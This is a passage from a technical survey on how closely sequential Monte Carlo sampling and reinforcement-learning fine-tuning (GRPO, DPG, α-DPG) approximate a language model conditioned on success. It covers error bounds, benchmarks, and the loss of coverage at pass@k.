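| Metropolis–Hastings correction | Bounded $L$, $\varepsilon$ of order $1/H$ | $L H^3$ | Needs a softened reward |
| VGB | Bounded $C_{\text{act}}$ and $C_\infty$ | $C_{\text{act}} C_\infty^5 H^3$ | Needs $\hat V = 0$ on all dead ends, or a softened reward |

Softening restores the assumptions, but $L$ can be as large as $e^{1/\beta}$ because a prefix that was almost certain to succeed can still end in failure. At $\beta = 0.1$ this maximum is about 22,000, which makes the factor $L^6$ in the SMC guarantee about $10^{26}$. At $\beta = 1$, $L^6$ is only about 400, but the softened target passes just 40 percent of the time on a prompt with $p = 0.2$.

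## Measuring sampling error in practice

The theorems guarantee little at the 32 or 64 particles that experiments use, so experimenters have to measure how close a sampler comes to the success-conditioned model $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}$. Benchmark accuracy gives a lower bound on the total variation distance, which is at least the sampler's failure rate. But even high accuracy gives no upper bound, as Dymetman's lopsided policy showed.

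The forward KL divergence splits into the part that accuracy measures and the part that it misses. If a sampler's output distribution $q$ passes with probability $s$, and $q^+$ is the distribution of its passing responses, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\|q) = -\log s + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\|q^{+}).$$

A benchmark estimates $s$. The second term depends on the mix of correct solutions.

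Some diagnostics use only quantities that every run already computes. Giannone and colleagues track the entropy of the particle weights, $-\sum_i w^i \log w^i$, divided by its maximum, $\log N$. Like the effective sample size, it measures only how even the weights are, so a low value is a warning, but sampling error can still be large when the value is high.

### Bounds on log p from both sides

An SMC run gives an estimate $\hat p$ of the success probability that is right on average. Since the logarithm is concave, $\log \hat p$ is too low on average, so averaging it over many runs gives a lower bound on $\log p$. Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound. They take one exact sample from the target and place it among the particles. At each round of resampling, one copy of its prefix always survives, while the other $N-1$ particles follow the usual rules. Averaging over these seeded runs gives

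$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}[\log \hat p] \;\leq\; \log p \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{seeded}}[\log \hat p].$$

Each gap is a KL divergence between ordinary and seeded runs, counting every token and every resampling choice. Discarding everything except the returned response cannot increase a KL divergence, so the lower gap is at least the reverse KL from the sampler's output to the target, and the upper gap is at least the forward KL. The sum of these two divergences is therefore at most the distance between the lower and upper bounds, even when $p$ is unknown.

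This example uses 32 independent base-model responses and a pass probability of $p = 0.01$. In a seeded run, one response is sure to pass, and $\log \hat p$ averages $-3.26$. The true $\log p$ is $-4.61$, so the forward KL is at most 1.34. Its actual value is 1.29.

The lower bound is less useful with a 0/1 verifier. All 32 responses fail in 72 percent of ordinary runs, which makes $\hat p$ zero and its logarithm minus infinity. This is correct, because a sampler that sometimes returns a failed response has an infinite reverse KL. But a finite average in an experiment then shows only that every run had at least one success. Softening the reward for failure makes the bound finite but, as before, changes the target.

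The upper bound needs an exact sample because comparing a sampler's own runs cannot reveal successes that they all miss. In the two-branch case, half of all successes begin with branch A. Suppose the twist is exact for B but a millionth for A. With 100 particles, nearly every run continues only from B, and the estimates centre on 0.09, half the true $p$ of 0.18. Because the estimates are similar, comparing them does not expose the error. If a run is seeded with an exact sample, however, the seed begins with A half the time. The sampler must keep that seed, and dividing by its tiny twist at the last step gives an estimate of about 900, which is impossible for a probability.

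Loula and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, estimate $\log p$ minus the reverse KL, also by treating a whole run as one draw from a larger space. Since $\log p$ is the same for every sampler, such estimates can rank samplers without an exact sample. However, omissions lower them only slightly. For example, losing branch A entirely lowers the estimate by $\log 2$, or 0.69.

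### What the bounds showed about twisted SMC and PPO

The earlier finding that twisted SMC came close to its target on toxic stories is based on these bounds, which met once there were enough particles. Zhao and colleagues used rejection sampling to get the exact samples for the upper bound.

The same tools can evaluate a fine-tuned model. If a program can compute the model's probability $q(y)$ for any response, then for a 0/1 verifier

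$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\|q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{q(y)}\right] - \log p,$$

and the bounds supply $\log p$. Zhao and colleagues compared a single pass guided by contrastively learned twists with two kinds of fine-tuning. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, minimizes the reverse KL here, while distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimizes the forward KL. The three tasks were toxic stories, one-star reviews, and writing 15 tokens that lead into 10 given ones. All three use graded weights instead of a 0/1 check.

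| Method | Stories, reverse KL | Stories, forward | Reviews, reverse | Reviews, forward | Infilling, reverse | Infilling, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided pass, contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.9 | 8.9 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.3 | 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.4 | 14.1 |

On toxic stories, PPO has the lowest reverse KL and the highest forward KL of the three, as expected if it no longer produces some kinds of story. The difference is modest there but much larger on infilling, where PPO's forward KL is nearly three times that of DPG. But on infilling, DPG trained on exact target samples and PPO only on its own output, so the training data may explain the gap as well as the objective does. These numbers don't measure SMC with resampling, because the guided pass in the table returns its single response uncorrected.

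Golowich and colleagues object that the gap between the bounds is only an upper limit on the sampling error, so a wide gap does not prove that the error is large. They also note that the gap cannot be used to compare SMC with other kinds of methods.

### Accepted responses as ground truth

A 0/1 verifier allows a more direct check. Every base-model response that passes is an exact sample from the conditioned model, so collecting 250 reference samples takes about 2,500 responses when the pass rate $p$ is 0.1 and about 250,000 when it is 0.001. On a benchmark with an answer key, collecting these samples is feasible for many problems.

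The same draws estimate $p$, provided that their number is fixed in advance. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, point out that the number of draws up to the first acceptance is an unbiased estimate of $1/p$, but its inverse is a biased estimate of $p$. At $p = 0.01$ the inverse averages 0.047, almost five times too high. (They make the point about single tokens, where the same arithmetic holds.)

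For best-of-N with an exact verifier, the error is $(1-p)^N$, so $p$ is the only quantity to measure. Shin, Jun and Pang (2026) prove in *Uniform Race* that no rule for choosing among $N$ independent draws can guarantee a lower error given only that the target makes no response more than $1/p$ times as likely as the proposal does. At $p = 0.01$ and $N = 32$ the error is 0.72, and SMC needs a lower error than this to justify its use of prefix scores.

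In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected the largest set of reference samples, for rare unwanted behaviour instead of correct answers. They sampled 50 million short responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B for each of 20 prompts and labelled them for seven behaviours that a text pattern can detect, such as profanity or a Chinese character. From these they chose 21 tasks with $p$ between 0.00001 and 0.1, and held out 250 successes per task as references.

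A sampler must show the behaviour in at least 10 percent of its responses, using no more than twice the usual compute per response. Xun and colleagues then compare only its successes with the references, in both directions of KL. Excluding failures avoids the infinite reverse KL, and the two directions catch different faults. In the earlier example, where the accepted responses have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a sampler that always returns the first has a reverse KL of only 0.51. Its forward KL is infinite, or 19.7 under the benchmark's rule that no single response may contribute more than 50.

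No method closely matched the target distribution with little computation. System prompts and steering vectors, which shift a network's internal activations, needed little computation but stopped improving after about 100,000 model calls. Fine-tuning on accepted responses from the base model kept improving and overtook them at around a million calls. Contrastive twist learning and the other training methods from earlier work did no better than this fine-tuning, apart from one difference smaller than its standard error. In one published example, fine-tuning with 3.7 million calls reached a forward KL of 3.1 and a reverse KL of 4.3, while a selected system prompt scored about 25 on both. Over 50 tokens, a divergence of 25 corresponds to a typical mismatch of a factor of 1.6 per token.

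Learned twists look much worse in these results than in those of Zhao and colleagues. One reason is that Zhao and colleagues' classifier gave partial credit to stories that were nearly toxic, which guides training before the first success, while Xun and colleagues gave every method only yes-or-no labels. Most of the high averages came from failed runs on the rarest tasks. A sampler that misses the 10 percent threshold gets the score of a program that repeats one fixed response, so the averages partly reflect how often samplers failed. The benchmark also leaves out SMC itself, because it requires the probability of each response under the sampler, which nobody can compute for SMC, and because 32 particles would far exceed the compute limit.

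### Switching prompts

Golowich and colleagues chose a target that they could sample directly. In their *prompt-switching* task, the base model is Qwen3-0.6B responding to one prompt, and the target is the same network responding to another. The reward is the ratio of a response's probabilities under the two prompts, so multiplying the base model by the reward gives the target. The same ratio for a prefix is its exact value:

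$$V(h) = \frac{M(h \mid \text{target prompt})}{M(h \mid \text{base prompt})},$$

where $M$ is the network. Exact values and exact samples are therefore both available, and the experimenter can vary one condition of the SMC theorem at a time. Each of the two main experiments used 32 particles and 50 instances.

The first experiment varied coverage, which is how much a single step can raise the value. The base prompt asked for a short story, and the target prompts asked for the same story in different styles. SMC used exact values for 32 tokens. The largest possible rise was too big to compute, so Golowich and colleagues used the average logarithm of the rise per token, which equals the KL divergence of the target from the base model divided by the length. Sampling error increased with this average.

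The second experiment varied the error of $\hat V$. Both prompts were the same, so every exact value was 1 and the base model was already sampling from the target. The scores instead favoured a different style of story, and their influence faded to zero by the last of 64 tokens. Resampling could therefore only do harm. The harm grew with the KL divergence between the correct distribution over prefixes and the one the scores implied (correlation 0.81), and further sets of prompts gave similar results. In a separate test, the error fell as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128, and SMC did better than importance sampling and best-of-N.

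So the two quantities in the theorem do predict which instances are hard. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that 32 particles are too few to bring SMC close to the target. Their error measure is also weak. At each position, they average the token's log-probability under each of the two prompts, once over SMC's outputs and once over exact samples, and add up the absolute differences between the averages. If the target is split evenly between two stories with the same log-probabilities, a sampler that always returns one of them has a measured error of zero. Every story in the task also has a positive reward, so no prefix is a dead end, whereas most prefixes may be dead ends on a hard mathematics problem.

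### Larger error, better answers

The prediction failed on mathematics, where a larger divergence often went with higher accuracy. Golowich and colleagues took ten MATH500 problems and varied the inverse temperature of the PRM, which stretches or compresses the differences between its scores. For each setting, they estimated the chi-square divergence between the conditioned model's prefixes and those that the scores imply. They measured accuracy as how often a randomly chosen final particle was correct, so picking the highest-scoring response cannot explain the result.

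They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong partial solutions but also some correct ones, and that the chi-square divergence is very sensitive to the loss of correct ones. A small example supports this. Suppose 9 percent of the base model's prefixes follow a common method that always succeeds, 1 percent follow a rare method that also always succeeds, and 90 percent are dead ends. A flat score gives them all the same value. A sharp score gives the common method 1 and everything else 0.001.

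| | Flat score | Sharp score |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes that can succeed | 10% | 99% |
| Rare method's share of those | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chi-square divergence | 9 | 91 |
| Forward KL | 2.30 | 0.60 |
| Total variation distance | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The chi-square divergence rises tenfold while the other two measures fall. Here the sharp score reduces sampling error, as measured by the quantity the theorems bound, so accuracy and sampling error do not conflict. The chi-square condition is sufficient for accurate sampling, but the theorem does not imply that sampling error must rise with the divergence.

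The conflict could also be real. A benchmark requires only one correct answer, however the model reaches it. If the two methods had been equally common and the sharp score had removed one of them, the total variation distance would be about 0.5, and accuracy would still be near 99 percent. Golowich and colleagues conclude that a theory of performance on such problems should require only that a sampler cover part of the conditioned model's probability.

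Noise is a third possibility. In the prompt-switching experiments, Golowich and colleagues gave up estimating the chi-square divergence because the ratios in it varied too much, and ten problems is also a small sample.

### Finding out which solutions go missing

An experimenter could use reference samples to decide between these explanations. For each problem, they would collect correct base-model responses, run SMC many times at each PRM setting, and compare the mix of methods among the correct answers. If sharpening the scores does not change the mix, the extra accuracy comes from better sampling. If only rare methods disappear, the chi-square divergence exaggerates the damage. If a single method comes to dominate, the sampler is turning into a search.

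Increasing the number of particles would also help. When the verifier sets the weights at the last step, every PRM setting has the same target, so the differences in the mix should shrink as the number of particles grows. When the PRM sets the weights, the differences can persist however many particles there are.

Detecting a gap of five percentage points in a method's share, at two standard errors, takes about 800 correct responses on each side. With $p = 0.1$, the references would take 8,000 base-model responses. Particles from one SMC run share prefixes, so each run of 32 can contribute only one independent response, and the SMC side would take at least 800 runs, or 25,600 particles.

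Measuring sampling error also requires deciding when two solutions use the same method. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, show that word overlap and distance between text embeddings are unreliable for this. By these measures, a reworded solution was often further from the original than a solution that used a different method. They instead had a language model group correct solutions by approach. It agreed with human labels on 85 percent of 80 pairs, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (80 percent).

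Their summary measure, the expected number of approaches among $N$ correct solutions, does not measure sampling error. If the conditioned model uses two approaches in the ratio 9:1, 16 solutions contain 1.8 approaches on average. If a sampler uses each approach half the time, the average is 2.0. The sampler therefore looks more diverse than its target, although the total variation distance between them is 0.4. Comparing each approach's share of the sampler's solutions with its share of the reference samples would reveal the error.

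## Whether reinforcement learning arrives at the conditioned model

Training is the other way to approximate the success-conditioned model $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}$. It changes the network once so that ordinary sampling follows a new distribution, whereas SMC leaves the network unchanged and uses extra computation on every response. Reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty has almost the same target as SMC in theory, but in practice trained models fall well short of it, and some fail on problems that the base model could solve with many attempts.

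The target cannot cause these failures. On every prompt with $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, both the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the conditioned model pass more often than the base model, so their pass@k is higher for every $k$. If pass@k falls after training, the trained model does not match the target on some prompts.

### One target, two divergences

A policy gradient algorithm draws responses from the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and moves the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

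$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\Big(v(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - b\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

The baseline $b$ can be any number that does not depend on $y$. It affects the noise in the estimate but not its average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, draws a group of responses to each prompt and uses the group's average reward as $b$.

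As derived in an earlier section, $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The gradient above is therefore $-\beta$ times the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, so each step reduces the reverse, mode-seeking KL to the softened target.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is simpler. A program samples from the base model, keeps the accepted responses and trains the network to predict them. For one prompt, the average loss is

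$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\|\pi_\theta) + \text{a constant},$$

where the constant is the entropy of the conditioned model. This is the forward, mass-covering KL to the conditioned model itself, and $\beta$ does not appear. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that the network can overfit a fixed pool of examples. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) avoids this by drawing new responses from the current policy and weighting each by $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, which gives the same average gradient. It also wastes fewer samples, because the policy passes more often as it improves.

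Fine-tuning on several prompts can introduce a bias that doesn't appear in the formula for one prompt. If the program makes the same number of attempts at every prompt and pools the successes, a prompt with $p = 0.5$ contributes 100 times as many examples as one with $p = 0.005$. The pooled loss then weights each prompt's forward KL by $p$. A network that can fit every prompt still reaches the same optimum, but one with limited capacity fits the easy prompts at the expense of the hard ones. Giving each prompt equal total weight removes the bias.

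### Why the two methods end in different places

With an unlimited network and unlimited training, policy gradient at a small $\beta$ and fine-tuning would produce nearly the same model. A limited network can only approximate that model, and the best approximation depends on which of the two divergences is minimised. In Dymetman's toy case, the forward KL from the conditioned model is 0.07 for the leaky policy and 0.91 for the lopsided one, so fine-tuning would produce the leaky policy, while policy gradient at a small $\beta$ would produce the lopsided one.

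The path of training also affects the result, even for a policy that can represent every distribution. In the example with accepted responses of probability 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, we can combine the failures into one response of probability 0.8 and give each response its own adjustable logit. Without a KL term, exact gradient ascent on the probability of passing raises each accepted response's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the logit of the most likely accepted response rises most. The table shows how the shares of the three accepted responses change.

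| Chance of passing | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (base model) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 90% | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| 99% | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 0% |

This calculation has no sampling noise and no limit on the network, so the distortion comes entirely from taking gradient steps on logits. An update that multiplied the probability of every accepted response by the same factor would keep the ratio at 6:3:1. A KL penalty would eventually restore that ratio, but its pull is proportional to $\beta$, so at a small $\beta$ this can take far longer than the training run.

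Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, describe the same feedback in GRPO and add the effect of sampling. They trained a small policy with three correct outputs and exactly observable probabilities. GRPO concentrated on the output that was most likely at the start. When the outputs started with equal probabilities, chance differences between samples made the policy collapse onto an arbitrary one. Rare responses are also hard to recover, because a response with probability 0.02 appears in only 15 percent of groups of eight samples, and when it does not appear, it gets no reinforcement while its competitors gain.

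At $\beta = 0$ nothing counteracts this drift, and the base model influences the result only as the starting point.

### Trading accuracy for coverage in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the reverse KL and propose α-DPG, which can move gradually between the two divergences. It rewards each response drawn from the current policy by

$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,$$

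with a cap of 10 to control the noise. A failed response gets $-1$. At $\alpha = 0$ this is DPG with the forward KL, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 the divergence approaches the reverse KL.

Suppose the policy makes an accepted response ten times as likely as the conditioned model does. The first term is 0.1 at $\alpha = 0$, 0.32 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.998 at $\alpha = 0.999$. So when $\alpha$ is low, responses that are already too common get little reward, while when $\alpha$ is near 1, all successes get almost the same reward, as in plain reinforcement learning.

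They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 Lean problems and tested it on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each. The method needs $p$ for each training problem to compute $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}(y)$, and they estimated it from the four responses already sampled for training. Using 128 base-model samples instead gave no clear benefit. The table shows selected results, including those for ReMax and GPG, two other policy gradient algorithms that they ran without a KL penalty.

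| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| Pass@k as the reward | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0$ | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| GRPO with extra reward for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.96$ | 69.6 | 86.0 |
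| GRPO, $\beta = 0$ | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha = 0.997$ | 72.2 | 83.5 |

Training with GRPO without a KL penalty raised the first-attempt success rate by 14.7 points but lowered coverage by 5.5 points. The base model was ahead by the time each model had 16 attempts per problem. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, the GRPO-trained model produced the same proof 16 times.

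For each of the seven baselines, at least one of the 13 α-DPG runs matched or beat it on both measures. But α-DPG had more runs, and so more chances to do well by luck. Each test problem is worth half a point, so the 2-point gain in coverage at $\alpha = 0.25$ is four problems. Moving $\alpha$ from 0.96 to 0.97 lowered pass@256 from 86.0 to 81.5, which suggests considerable noise. The overall trade-off is clearer than the ranking of neighbouring methods.

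The results are also weaker evidence against the reverse KL than they appear. Most of the baselines used $\beta = 0$, so their objectives gave no weight to preserving the base model's proportions. GRPO with $\beta = 0.1$ does minimize a reverse KL, and it scored within about one point of the forward-KL version on both measures. Keeping any reference to the base model may therefore matter more than the direction of the divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising $\alpha$ gradually during training to test whether the path or the final optimum causes the loss, but they leave this to future work.

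None of these models is close to the conditioned model. The base model proved 86.5 percent of the test problems within 256 attempts, so the conditioned model would prove at least that many on the first attempt. The best trained model proved 72.2 percent. Training did not include the test problems, however, so part of this gap is a failure to generalize.

Pass@k measures coverage, not variety, so a lower pass@256 means that the model now nearly always fails on some problems. Losing variety on the training problems could cause this indirectly, if the model carries fewer proof methods over to new problems. The α-DPG models that used a wider range of lemmas tended to have higher pass@256 and lower pass@1. This fits the explanation, but a correlation across a few related models does not establish it.

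### Does training only reweight the base model?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) started a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that its base model lacks. According to the summary in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026), Yue and colleagues found across several algorithms, model families and kinds of task that training can raise pass@1 while the base model solves more problems given many attempts. Critics of reinforcement learning take this as evidence that it draws out existing abilities without adding any. In the subtitle of *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim the opposite, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the reasoning boundaries of language models.

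Later measurements are mixed. The table shows percentages before and after training. The Omni-MATH and MATH500 results are Zhou's averages over three training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. The contest results come from Brantley and colleagues, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on 120 problems from four competitions.

| Benchmark and algorithm | Pass@1 | Pass@k | $k$ |
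|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, GRPO with $\beta = 0$ | 55.3 → 70.0 | 86.5 → 81.0 | 256 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems), GRPO | 10.2 → 25.1 | 69.1 → 68.3 | 256 |
| MATH500, GRPO | 34.5 → 74.1 | 96.2 → 97.2 | 256 |
| Four contests, GRPO | 15.2 → 21.0 | 42.5 → 49.2 | 32 |
| Four contests, PPO | 15.2 → 21.5 | 42.5 → 55.0 | 32 |

Only the Lean result shows a large loss. On Omni-MATH, all three runs scored below the base model at 256 attempts, but the average gap of 0.8 points is small enough to be noise. The contest gains do not refute Yue and colleagues, since 32 attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up. On Omni-MATH, the trained model still led by three points at 64 attempts.

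Lean is also the cleanest of these tests, because lucky guesses can pass the others. A base model that guesses correctly once in 200 attempts on average has a 72 percent chance of passing at least once in 256. A trained model that stops guessing would lose this coverage without losing any ability to solve the problem.

Reweighting can achieve more than the dispute suggests. The conditioned model only reweights the base model's outputs, yet on Omni-MATH it would be right on the first attempt at least 69 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent after GRPO. Reweighting and discovery also differ only in degree. Raising a proof's probability from one in a billion to one in ten is reweighting according to the formula, but it would look like a discovery to anyone using the model.

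### When coverage shrinks

Zhou finds the losses on *boundary* problems, which the base model solves less than 10 percent of the time but has more than a 40 percent chance of solving within 256 attempts ($p$ between about 0.002 and 0.1). On the boundary problems in a separate set of 3,000, GRPO's pass@256 fell by 39 points.

The explanation is that small groups often contain no correct response. With eight responses per prompt and $p = 0.01$, 92 percent of groups contain none. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so it gives GRPO no learning signal for that prompt. Meanwhile, updates on other prompts change the shared parameters and can make the rare correct response even rarer. Once the policy almost never samples that response, training can no longer reinforce it.

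As a remedy, Zhou draws eight responses from the frozen base model for each prompt. If at least one passes, GRPO trains on the prompt as usual. If none passes, the program drops the reward for that prompt and only penalizes divergence from the base model. On Omni-MATH this raised pass@1 to 29.0 percent and pass@256 to 73.0, so it beat both the base model and ordinary GRPO on both measures. Single runs of simpler remedies also helped with coverage:

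| Method | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0 | 68.4 | −39 |
| GRPO, stopped at step 300 of 1,000 | 25.0 | 70.2 | −16 |
| KL penalty on every prompt | 23.8 | 70.3 | −18 |
| No training on prompts with zero successes in eight | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |
| KL penalty on those prompts only | 28.8 | 73.2 | +2 |

The last 700 steps of GRPO apparently lowered coverage without improving first-attempt accuracy. Leaving out the hardest prompts also removed most of the loss on boundary problems, which Zhou had held out from training. This is hard to explain if groups without a success provide no learning signal, because the hardest prompts mostly produce such groups. Part of the loss may come from the occasional groups with one or two successes.

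Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, but only 201 such problems across all difficulty levels. Both figures can be right only if they refer to different sets of problems, so where the losses occur needs an independent check. The benchmark averages do not depend on these counts.

### Keeping or changing the target

Several proposals change the training objective, some to reach the success-conditioned model more reliably and others to target a different model. The table gives the optimum of each objective for a network that can represent any distribution.

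| Proposal | Proportions among correct responses | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| α-DPG | As in the base model | 1 |
| KL penalty among correct responses only | As in the base model | 1 |
| Regression to the optimal policy | As in the base model | $p^*$, close to 1 for small $\beta$ |
| Pass@k reward with a KL penalty | As in the base model | Lower on easy prompts, higher on very hard ones |
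| Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization | All equal | 1 |

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* keeps the conditioned model as the target. Its argument is that an ordinary KL penalty protects too much, since it also ties the policy to the base model's failures and to its low pass rate. Gradient descent on its penalty among correct responses, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\|\pi_\theta^{+})$, moves the parameters in the direction

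$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta^{+}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

As in contrastive twist learning, the two averages cancel when the proportions match. If none of the current model's responses to a prompt passes, the program has only the first average, so for that prompt it just fine-tunes on the base model's successes.

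The proof that this objective leads to the conditioned model assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts. But the training procedure applies them to separate sets of prompts, because it is meant to preserve earlier skills while the model learns a new task. On the new task's prompts, the penalty therefore constrains the relative probabilities of correct responses only through what the network generalizes from the other prompts.

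Brantley and colleagues' algorithm, A\*-PO, also keeps the usual target. At the optimal policy, $\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = v(y) - V^*$ for every response, where $V^* = \beta\log Z$ is the prompt's optimal value. A\*-PO estimates $V^*$ from base-model responses, then fits the policy to this equation by least squares. It needs only one new response per prompt at each step because it does not compute a group average. In the contest experiment, A\*-PO trained in 49 hours, compared with 90 for GRPO, and reached an average pass@1 of 21.6 percent and pass@32 of 50.8 percent.

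This regression is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning than it looks. The gradient of the squared error on fresh samples is

$$-2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\Big(v(y) - V^* - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right],$$

which is the policy gradient from the start of this section with $b = V^*$, apart from the sign and a constant factor. The first step on each batch therefore reduces the same reverse KL on average. It also means that a poor estimate of $V^*$ adds noise to this step without moving the target. That is fortunate, since the estimate uses a much larger $\beta$ than the training does.

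Training took 28 percent less time and gave the best accuracy on MATH500 when it left out prompts on which all eight base-model responses failed. The test measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether coverage of hard problems fell.

Matrenok and colleagues change how hard training pushes on each prompt. A pass@k reward with a KL penalty has the same optimum as the ordinary reward with a separate KL strength for every prompt,

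$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}}.$$

For $\beta = 0.1$ and $k = 8$, the effective strength is about 0.84 on a prompt with $p = 0.2$ and 0.08 on a one-in-a-million prompt. The pass@k reward lowers the optimal pass rate on the first prompt to 45 percent, as calculated earlier, and raises it on the second from 2 to 23 percent. The argument for deliberately giving up first-attempt accuracy in this way is that a user who makes eight attempts gains little from more certainty on the first prompt and a lot from progress on the second. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the optimum still approaches the conditioned model, but slowly. At $\beta = 0.001$, the optimum for $p = 0.2$ passes only 69 percent of the time.

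The formula lets existing algorithms train for pass@k without drawing $k$ responses at a time. Matrenok and colleagues estimated each prompt's $p$ once from base-model samples and trained two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on MATH. On the 2026 AIME, the gains from training with $k = 1$ shrank as the number of attempts grew. Training with a larger $k$ usually did somewhat worse than $k = 1$ on the first attempt but better over many attempts. With one new response per prompt, the method matched a dedicated pass@k algorithm that needs at least $k$.

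Only Lochab and colleagues reject the base model's proportions. Their target gives every correct response the same probability, which they argue limits the worst-case loss if one correct response stops working after training and nobody knows in advance which. In the example with shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the conditioned model could lose 60 percent of its successes, while an even split would lose a third whichever response failed.

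Their second argument is that an even split maximizes reward plus a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. This is strictly true only in the limit as the bonus goes to zero, because with any positive bonus the optimal policy gives failures some probability. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution, so this target is also a success-conditioned model, with a uniform base.

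Lochab and colleagues change GRPO so that underrepresented correct responses get a larger share of the update. In tests on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five mathematics benchmarks, they report competitive pass@1 and gains in pass@k of up to 10 percentage points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024 with 64 attempts, where 10 points is three problems.

Assigning equal probabilities is difficult because it requires deciding what counts as one response. If one solution method has a million correct wordings and another has a thousand, sampling evenly over texts produces the first method 99.9 percent of the time. Long texts also vastly outnumber short ones, so a uniform distribution would consist mostly of padded solutions. Lochab and colleagues avoid this in their theory by treating all solutions with the same strategy as one response, but a training program then needs a reliable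 way to recognize strategies. Keeping the base model's proportions requires no such decision and favours the kind of text that people write. But those proportions also reflect how often a method appeared in the training data, which is no guide to how useful it will be on a new problem.
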